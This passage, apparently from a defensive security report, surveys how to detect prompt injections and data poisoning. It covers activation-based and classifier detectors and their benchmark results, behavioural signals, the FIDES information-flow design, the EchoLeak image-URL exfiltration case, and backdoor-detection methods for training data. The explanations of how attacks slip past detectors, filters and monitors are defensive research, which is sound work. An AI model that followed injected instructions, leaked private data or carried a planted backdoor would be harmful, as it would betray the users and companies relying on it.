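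PVDetector is designed for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as one that may answer only questions about recipes. Its developers pair 30 permitted questions with 30 forbidden ones and run them through the model. At each layer *l*, they take the model's internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers, and subtract the average for permitted questions from the average for forbidden ones. The result, *v<sub>l</sub>*, is a direction associated with breaking the assistant's rules. For a new message with internal state *h<sub>l</sub>*, the score at that layer is

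*s<sub>l</sub>* = (*h<sub>l</sub>* · *v<sub>l</sub>*) / ‖*v<sub>l</sub>*‖

PVDetector keeps the layers where the gap between permitted and forbidden questions is at least as large as in the final layer. It combines these layers' scores and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

In the main tests on the recipe assistant, the detector missed no more than 0.33% of attacks. The developers set the threshold on 100 harmless questions to give at most 1% false positives, but the measured rate was 2.7% on the recipe assistant and 3.67% on a factory-monitoring assistant. Some difference is unsurprising, because 1% of 100 questions is a single question.

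The test set may also have made the task easier because it included only forbidden questions that the assistant had refused before the attack was added. The attacks came from users, so the results may not apply to emails or tool outputs. When the developers tested PVDetector on a travel assistant using a direction learned from the recipe assistant, it missed 25% of one kind of attack on the Llama model.

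AttentionTracker, AlignSentinel and PVDetector all need access to a model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. A company could run a small open model just to read incoming text, but that model may respond to the text differently from the hosted model.

### What each check costs

Wang, Xiao and colleagues timed several detectors on one graphics processor, with an assistant built on an eight-billion-weight Llama model:

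| Detector | Kind | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Small classifier | 0.05 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Small classifier | 0.05 |
| PVDetector | Model internals | 0.11 |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | 1.45 |
| AttentionTracker | Model internals | 1.59 |

The figure for AttentionTracker contradicts its developers' claim that the check adds almost no overhead because the model computes attention anyway. That claim applies when the detector reads attention from a run the assistant already needs. A separate run just for detection would add much more overhead, which may explain the difference.

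Judges add another full model call for each text, which Wang and colleagues identify in their survey as a common drawback. Chen and colleagues estimate that BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor, while the leading commercial models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. For an agent that reads dozens of pages per task, the choice of detector could noticeably affect the price.

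### How fifteen detectors performed on tool outputs

Companies often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested whether those scores predict performance inside an agent, where much of the text consists of records, lists and confirmation messages. The study covered fifteen detectors and two judges, the Qwen judge and another built on Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu used two simulated environments. AgentDojo has tools for office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench has customer-service tools for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. No attacker had planted instructions, so all 339 outputs from AgentDojo and all 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless.

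Liu placed AgentDojo's own injections wherever the benchmark allows an outsider to write, then ran the same calls again. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run and as harmless otherwise. This avoided the errors of the earlier text search and produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. τ-bench has no injections of its own, so Liu added attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly control. This produced another 584 injected outputs. The study also used BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

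Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, since an agent reads many more harmless outputs than malicious ones and even 1% can mean a lot of alerts. The study also measured false positives at the default threshold. One flagged output can stop a whole task, so Liu counted how many harmless tasks each detector would block:

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
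|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
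| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

The false-positive columns use the default threshold, and the last three columns use the threshold that gives 1% false positives on each set. For example, at its default threshold PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Raising the threshold to reduce false positives to 1% lowered its detection rate to 2.1%. One of the harmless outputs it flagged, a message confirming a password update, received the maximum score of 1.00.

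A detector's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Liu measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. False-positive rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67. A company can therefore learn something useful about a detector without any attacks, by running its own harmless tool outputs through it.

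### Training data and input format

Liu then tried to find out why the rankings changed. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough public information about their training data for this to be checked. PIGuard's data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers that appear in the test. Liu's main results used only BIPIA attacks that were absent from that data, but the attacks still appeared in familiar kinds of documents, and PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%.

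PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. Only nine attacks were unfamiliar, so the small difference means little, but having seen an attack's wording clearly gave no large advantage. Horizon-Labs' developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between that training data and the attacks in any of the benchmarks, yet Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks.

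Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs that have the same form as their training data. The evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from two detectors that also differ in size and in how much text they can read. The search found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrased attacks. Even so, a detector trained on emails may do no better on database records or an agent's memory entries than PIGuard did on AgentDojo.

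Changing how an input is formatted or labelled can reduce false positives. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection at the default threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" lowered Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they don't make an unsuitable detector reliable. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

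Injections with some goals were also much harder to detect than others. BIPIA includes injections that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but the next best detector caught 39% and the rest caught no more than 20%. AgentDojo's attacks all ask for actions, so a high score there is weak evidence that a detector can catch BIPIA's harmless-task injections.

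Liu acknowledges that simulated tools return tidier text than real web pages and business software, so the percentages will differ in practice. Liu also chose the 1% thresholds using the same harmless outputs as the test, which favours the detectors. On AgentDojo, that threshold depends on about six harmless outputs. For the Llama judge, a few unusual outputs widened the 95% interval around its 55.3% detection rate to between 26.6% and 75.2%. Liu describes the detection rates as upper limits because all the attacks were fixed in advance.

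### Injections found on real web pages

BrowseSafe++ addresses one of these gaps by using injections that attackers placed on websites. Of its 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages, 32,187 use injections found between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. Chen and colleagues kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding pages to remove private information.

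The pages and injections cover dozens of languages. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because an English injection appears on a page in another language. The main results combine all languages, so a detector with a good overall score may still perform poorly in Russian or Japanese.

Each page also comes in four views, because browser agents read pages in different forms. HTML is the page's code, and Markdown is a simplified text version. An accessibility tree lists the page's text and controls, as software for blind users would need them, while a screenshot shows what a person would see. Chen and colleagues checked that every injection appeared in all four views. Half the test pages contain an attack, so the share of attacks caught follows from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report. The table gives that share, with the false-positive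 rate in brackets:

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% (1.4%) | 94% (7.4%) | 92% (5.8%) | 93% (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% (14.3%) | 97% (15.1%) | 96% (13.8%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% (45.9%) | 88% (33.3%) | 90% (26.4%) | 83% (28.1%) |

BrowseSafe-Guard uses one classifier for the text views and another for screenshots. With stricter thresholds that give a false-positive rate of about 1%, the text classifier still catches about 97% of attacks in HTML, but only about 83% in Markdown or the accessibility tree. A company should therefore test a detector on the view its agent reads.

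Detectors also miss different attacks in different views. The open model GPT-OSS caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. Checking every view would take more computation and could add false positives.

GPT-6 Astra had no special training for this benchmark, whereas BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 of its pairs. BrowseSafe-Guard's developers tested it on other pairs from the same collection, so Liu's warning about PIGuard also applies here. The collection may also over-represent attacks that current detectors can recognise, because most of its injections were included only after a classifier or pattern rule flagged them and language models then voted to accept them. New combinations of attack type, location and goal kept appearing in every quarter of 2026, which is a reason to retest detectors on recent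 examples.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu reports a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which defences that worked against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. A detector's success rate can therefore drop sharply once someone targets it. Jia and colleagues report little loss in their own tests of adaptive attacks, as does the PVDetector paper, but those tests were small.

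Defenders reply that a filter still makes attackers work harder and produces alerts they would not otherwise have. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this. They placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, where it blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. They then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The filter raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0 and reduced the share of tasks where the attacker succeeded within eight attempts from 79% to 60%. After 64 attempts, however, the attacker had succeeded on 84% of tasks with the filter and 94% without it. The filter also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

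A filter is therefore more useful against attackers who reuse the same text on many targets than against a patient attacker who concentrates on one. Failed attempts can warn a security team only if the attacker makes them against the live system rather than a private copy. The successful attempt may produce no alert, since 848 of the 862 successful attacks on the filtered agent used pages that BrowseSafe-Guard had passed. The user may not notice either. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other data, the agent also completed the user's task.

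## Detecting an injection from what the system does

When a text detector misses an injection, the assistant's later actions can still reveal the attack. To do harm, an injection usually has to change the assistant's answer or make it read or send something, and software can record all three. If a malicious email makes the assistant copy invoices to an unknown address, the tool calls are the same whether the email is in English or Japanese.

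Microsoft tells developers to design their systems assuming that some indirect injections will succeed. Behavioural detectors, which examine actions instead of text, are useful against those attacks. To prevent harm, they have to run inline, checking actions before they are carried out, because the assistant has already begun to follow the injected instruction.

### Five signals

| Signal | What the detector reads | Rule | Typical false alarm | Blind spot |
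|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call outside the user's task or permissions | The request, the account's permissions and each tool call | Alert if the task doesn't need the call or the account may not make it | The assistant checks a calendar the user didn't mention | A permitted call with a wrong detail, such as an attacker's account number |
| Private data flowing outward | The source and sensitivity of what the assistant has read, and where it sends data | Alert if private data leaves after the assistant has read untrusted content | An employee answers a customer using an internal file | Private data that nobody has labelled as private |
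| Planted marker string in output | Answers, links and the contents of tool calls | Alert on an exact match | An administrator copies a marked document on purpose | A summary or translation that leaves out the marker |
| Unusual sequence or volume of calls | The order, number and timing of tool calls | Alert if a session differs sharply from earlier ones with similar tasks | An employee asks the assistant to sort a year's mail | An attack that needs only one or two ordinary calls |
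| New outside address | Recipients, links, images and web requests | Alert if the address is neither in the request nor on an approved list | The first message to a new customer | An approved service that relays data elsewhere |

A simple lookup can check a tool call against an account's permissions, but checking it against the user's task takes judgement, and many systems use another language model for that. Tighter permissions make the lookup more useful. If the email assistant can send messages only while an employee is asking it to, any attempt to send one at another time is suspicious. Microsoft recommends short-lived permissions of this kind, which the system removes after each use.

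The task check also depends on an accurate record of what the user asked for. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found that one browser extension could forge a user's click in another, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The forged click could make the assistant run a built-in task and read the user's email. This attack doesn't need injected text, but like a well-hidden injection, it would probably leave a misleading record of an apparent user request followed by a permitted call.

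To detect private data leaving the system, software needs a way to identify which data is private. OpenAI describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when a web request would send a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way. Asking the user works well for unusual but legitimate requests as long as it happens rarely, because people who see many such questions tend to approve them without reading.

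A marker is a random string that a defender hides in a system prompt or confidential document and that ordinary answers shouldn't contain. A long random string almost never appears by chance, so finding the marker in the system's output is strong evidence that the text around it has leaked. If each document has its own marker, a match also identifies the source. A match doesn't prove an injection, since the assistant may have quoted the document by mistake. The absence of a match proves very little, because an assistant can leak a document's contents without copying the marker.

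The operator needs a baseline number of tool calls for each kind of task. Summarising the morning's mail might normally take three calls, while preparing a report takes 40. A limit on calls would also stop some attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences they surveyed protects against these or other attacks meant to exhaust an agent. An attack that makes the model reason at great length without calling a tool would show up in token counts instead.

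A detector for new addresses has to cover web addresses as well as email recipients. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that software requesting a web page sends the page's full address to the site, which commonly logs it. An attacker can therefore receive private data that the assistant put in the address, even if the page is empty. Loading an image works the same way, and many applications load images automatically. The detector should check the whole address, not just the site's name.

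### A rule for the email assistant

Several of these signals are weak on their own, because employees constantly receive mail from strangers, open internal files and write to people outside the company. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. The rule below flags a session in which the assistant reads untrusted content, then reads private data, and then tries to send something to an address the user didn't choose.

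```
at the start of a session:
    untrusted_read = no
    private_read = no
    approved = addresses the user typed or selected

after each tool result or retrieved document:
    if untrusted_read = yes and the result contains private data:
        private_read = yes
    if the result contains text from outside the company:
        untrusted_read = yes

before each message, web request, or answer with a link or image:
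    if private_read = yes
       and the destination is outside the company
       and the destination is not in approved:
           hold it and raise an alert
```

In the harmless session, an employee selects a supplier's email and asks the assistant to reply with a delivery date. In the hostile session, an employee asks it to summarize the morning's mail, which includes a malicious email.

| Step | Harmless session | Hostile session |
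|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the supplier's email. *untrusted_read* becomes yes. | The assistant reads the inbox, including the malicious email. *untrusted_read* becomes yes. |
| 2 | It looks up the date in an internal schedule. *private_read* becomes yes. | It searches the company's files for invoices. *private_read* becomes yes. |
| 3 | It requests a reply to the supplier. The employee selected her email, so her address is approved and the software sends the reply. | It requests a message to an unknown outside address. The software holds the message and raises an alert. |

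Without the list of approved addresses, the rule would flag both sessions. The software must build that list from what the employee typed or selected. If it asked the model which recipients the employee intended, a malicious email could influence the answer. Because the list includes the supplier, the rule would miss an attack in which the supplier's email told the assistant to add confidential prices to the reply.

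The rule also misses attacks in which the assistant reads the private data first, or reads it in the same step as the malicious email. An inbox often contains both. The operator can fix this by setting *private_read* whenever the assistant reads private data, regardless of what came before. This catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sessions.

Both values reset to "no" when a new session starts, but the assistant's memory may still contain a note from a malicious email. The software should therefore label that note as untrusted when saving it, and set *untrusted_read* again when a later session loads it.

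### Designs that enforce a policy

Some developers build similar checks into the agent itself, so that it cannot make a forbidden call. Wang and colleagues describe one such design, CaMeL, which separates planning from execution to keep untrusted data from altering the plan. A team at Microsoft built another, FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). One label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

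When the agent combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one file, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software can check two policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data has influenced it. The second concerns data leaving the system. If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set who would receive it, the software allows the call only if

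*R* ⊆ *S*

so every recipient must be a permitted reader. This second policy would stop the supplier from receiving confidential prices. It would also stop the delivery date from going out unless someone had marked it as suitable for suppliers.

Used alone, these policies would make an email assistant almost useless, because everything it did after reading a stranger's email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The software stores each email under a name and gives the planning model only that name. The planning model can then tell a tool to send the email to a colleague without reading the email itself. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the email, and the software stores its summary under another name.

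Sometimes the plan depends on what an email contains, for instance when the user wants a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. The second model can then answer yes or no. A malicious email might cause the wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the planning model.

When a call breaks a policy, FIDES blocks it and reports the violation to the agent, which can continue with the rest of the task. An operator can record the violation as a security event, with the requested tool, the data's labels and the policy that blocked the call. An analyst can check such an event more easily than a classifier's score of 0.87, because it shows which policy the call broke.

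### What the policies cost

A violation doesn't always mean that there was an attack. Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks agents completed on the AgentDojo benchmark, with and without the policy checks. All the agents in this table used the model GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
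| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. The policies did not reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate on travel tasks because they let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted data. Even without checks, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, partly because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks with checks from 41% to 68%, so better models should recover some of the lost tasks. The policies will still block tasks that depend on following instructions from an untrusted source.

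With policy checks on, the ordinary agent failed four out of five harmless chat tasks, mostly because of the checks. If a company raised an alert for every blocked call, its analysts would spend most of their time investigating harmless calls.

By Costa and colleagues' count, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and none succeeded against any agent with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded 20 successes against the ordinary agent with checks and 3 against FIDES. The researchers excluded these because the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text. Attacks in that last group would still be successes against a company that is harmed by altered text. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if an AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where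 attacks will appear.

Wang and colleagues tested other defences that control actions, using GPT-4o-mini and tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it reads. Two of them, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly all attacks meant to make the agent use the wrong tool, but neither helped much when an attack changed a detail within the right call, such as the account number for a payment. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of harmless tasks, and it took less time than an unprotected agent only because so many tasks were refused early. Task Shield, which uses a language model to compare each action with the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as an unprotected agent.

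FIDES could require the account number itself to come from a trusted source, which would stop that attack. But this rule would also stop the assistant from paying a new supplier using the account number on an emailed invoice. A company could instead have an employee confirm each new account number, and let the assistant pay known suppliers without asking.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chat messages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve that email along with internal information. The instructions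 then caused Copilot to put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's application loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step of the attack to the safeguards that failed. A defender could have found evidence at five points:

| Point | Available evidence | What happened to the safeguard |
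|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Instructions to collect sensitive information | Microsoft's injection classifier missed them because they appeared to address a person |
| Copilot retrieves the email | An outsider's text in the same context as internal data | Copilot had no barrier between them |
| Copilot writes the answer | An outside address containing private data | A filter meant to remove outside links missed it |
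| The application loads the image | A web request containing the data | The request passed through an approved Microsoft service |
| Someone reviews the session | A retrieved email that the answer doesn't list as a source | The user saw no sign that the email was involved |

Ravia thinks the clearest warning was that an email from outside the company told the assistant to use information that wasn't in the email. A text detector could look for such instructions, but the combination of a retrieved email, private data and an outside address is easier to recognise than the wording. The rule for the email assistant could have caught the answer before the application displayed it, but only in the version that ignores the order in which the assistant reads things, because Copilot could retrieve the email and the private data together. The rule would also have needed to identify the final destination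 of the image request, because the address began with the name of a Microsoft service.

Most of this evidence was on Microsoft's systems. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from the provider's systems, so the request might not appear in the user's browser history or the company's own monitoring. A customer can find out about such an attack only if the provider detects it or shares the necessary logs.

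Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The two organizations disagree about whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and whether it can alter data as well as disclose it.

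Both scores measure how much damage an attack could do, not whether one took place. In the same record, an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 14 June 2025 lists exploitation as "none". Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected, but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. EchoLeak is a demonstrated vulnerability in a widely used product, with no known criminal use. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, but they are referring to the researchers' demonstration. Willison sees it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in about a dozen products.

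Microsoft's later defences address several of the five points. Microsoft (2025) lists tools that detect injections, limits on data access, requests for user consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. The fixed rules work even when the malicious email goes undetected, but only against routes that someone has already discovered.

### Attacks with no unusual action

An injection can also do harm by changing only the assistant's answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes an assistant produce an empty summary. If the user asked it to summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague, the assistant still reads the right emails and contacts the right person, so FIDES would allow this under the policy that protects only the choice of action. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trustworthy, but then the assistant couldn't summarise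 mail from strangers.

A biased summary is harder to notice than an empty one. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the button manipulates the finance chief's AI assistant. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. It strongly recommends one, and the company commits millions to a contract. The assistant read about suppliers and recommended one, as the finance chief asked, so the attack might not produce any of the five signals.

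Wang and colleagues tested a related attack, in which injected text interferes with a calculation or comparison before the agent acts. An agent told to find the cheapest supplier might choose another one and order from it, using a tool it has permission to use. The defences they tested often failed to stop this because they checked whether the agent was allowed to place an order, not whether it had compared the prices correctly.

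Ordinary software can repeat the calculation behind a price comparison and find an error, but a recommendation based on reputation or quality has no single correct answer to check against. Rerunning the request without the suspect document wouldn't show whether it contained an injection, since removing an honest review could also change the recommendation.

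## Screening training data, document stores and agent memory

Training sets, document stores and agent memory can all hold content from outsiders that influences a model later. A recommendation biased by such content can look normal when the assistant writes it, but the content has often been in storage for days or months. A defender can therefore check the content when someone adds it, when a model reads it, or in a later audit.

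| | Training data | Document store | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who can add content | Website owners, contractors, users whose conversations the developer reuses | Anyone whose files or pages the software indexes | Anyone whose email or invitation the agent reads |
| Check on writing | Record the source and a hash; compare with the last version | Limit who may add; label the source; hold new entries | The same, plus a check on what the agent wants to remember |
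| Check on reading | Filter the whole set before the training run | Screen the passages retrieved for one request | Screen the entries retrieved for one request |
| Audit | Trace a bad behaviour to the examples behind it | List every answer that used a document | List every action that used an entry |

A training run uses the whole dataset before anyone knows what users will ask. A document store or agent memory supplies a few entries for each request, so a check at that point can also test whether each entry is relevant to the request.

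### Recording where training data came from

A source record gives each file's origin, the date of collection, the person or program that added it, and a hash. An intruder who can change the file may also be able to change the recorded hash, so the developer signs the list of hashes with a private key kept on another system. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is unchanged. Just before training, software can recompute every hash and leave out files that don't match.

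Signed hashes help against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pages, as long as the hashes date from when the developer chose the pages. Checking the hashes also rejects pages that an honest owner has updated. The hashes can't show that a page was clean to begin with, so a poisoned page that an attacker publishes before the developer collects it still gets a valid hash.

Comparing dataset versions reduces how much people have to review. If a set of two million examples gains 30,000 between versions, reviewers can concentrate on those 30,000 and on any old examples whose text or label has changed. They can also look for a website or account that contributes much more than before. If the new model misbehaves and the old one didn't, it makes sense to investigate the changes first.

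In CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data, software scans the dataset for shifts in its distribution and for odd labels, and a person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns. The playbook sets an example threshold of 0.85 for the anomaly score but leaves the calculation to a separate program, so a team that adopts the playbook still has to choose a detection method.

Duplicate detection takes relatively little computation. Identical files have identical hashes, and software can find near-copies by counting the short word sequences that two documents share. A poisoner usually needs many examples of the same behaviour, and copying is the easiest way to make them. The poisoner can evade a search for whole-document copies by varying the text around a fixed trigger, but the trigger phrase still recurs across the documents.

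### Outlier detection and its assumptions

Outlier detectors flag examples that differ from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced an influential early method for image classifiers. A classifier converts each image into a long list of numbers, called its representation. A backdoor trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to give it a lot of weight, and the representations of the poisoned images form a separate group.

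To find that group, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and takes all the examples with one label. The software computes their average representation, *R̂*, and the direction *v* in which the representations vary most around that average. The outlier score of example *x<sub>i</sub>*, with representation *R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), is

τ<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *R̂*) · *v*)<sup>2</sup>

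If the defender believes a label has at most *k* poisoned examples, the software removes the 1.5*k* with the highest scores. It repeats this for every label, and the defender then trains a new model from scratch. Tran and colleagues tested the method on a set with 5,000 images per label, where 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify about 90% of images carrying the trigger. The retrained model's error rate on those images was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

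The method needs labels, an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and a clear gap between the two groups. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if

‖μ<sub>*D*</sub> − μ<sub>*W*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> ≥ 6σ<sup>2</sup>/ε

where μ<sub>*D*</sub> and μ<sub>*W*</sub> are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ<sup>2</sup> is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share, which must be below one half. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. The required distance grows as the share shrinks. The method may still work when the gap is smaller, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

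Later image attacks broke these assumptions. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images were not well separated from the clean ones, and the method found none of them in most tests. It failed even though the researchers told it which label to search and let it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. Adding more poison doesn't necessarily make detection easier. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that when 10% of an image set was poisoned, the score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The poisoned images made up half of one class, which is outside the range of the 2018 proof, but the 2026 paper doesn't explain the failure.

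### Outlier detection on language-model data

Most text used to train language models has no labels, so researchers have had to adapt these methods. They have applied spectral signatures most directly to models that write or analyse code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tested could succeed 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, so detection matters even at low poisoning rates.

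*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on poisoned code with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34, on a set where a fifth of the examples were poisoned. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. On a set with no poison, the method flagged about a tenth of the examples.

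These detectors struggle partly because they judge each example by comparing it with the others. *GradSentry* (2026) argues that this makes them dependent on the amount of data and unreliable when poisoned examples are greatly outnumbered. It examines each example's gradient, which is the change that training on that example would make to the model. GradSentry flags an example if the change to the model's last layer is spread unusually evenly over many directions, so it can score an example without finding others like it.

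Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a model to admire a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable approval of it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject.

The researchers ran the data through several filters before training GPT-4.1 mini on it. The table shows how often the model then answered "name your favourite" questions with the target. Models trained on clean data rarely did so.

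| Filter applied first | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of examples | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language-model judge, told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

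Spectral signatures did no better than deleting examples at random. This was an unfavourable test for an outlier detector, however, because every example in these sets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare with. The representations also came from a general-purpose text model, whereas the 2018 method takes them from the model under attack. These limitations don't apply to the judge, which reads examples for suspicious content. It flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target, even though it was given both the target and the technique.

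Basic filters can still stop simple attacks. In one dataset, where the poisoned examples contained an odd inserted word, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught all of them. The harder data looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not test whether human reviewers could find a pattern in it.

### Why about 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, for example, larger models would be safer, because most attackers couldn't plant that much of a huge training set. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

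The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, counting three runs of each setup and extra runs that varied the amount of clean data.

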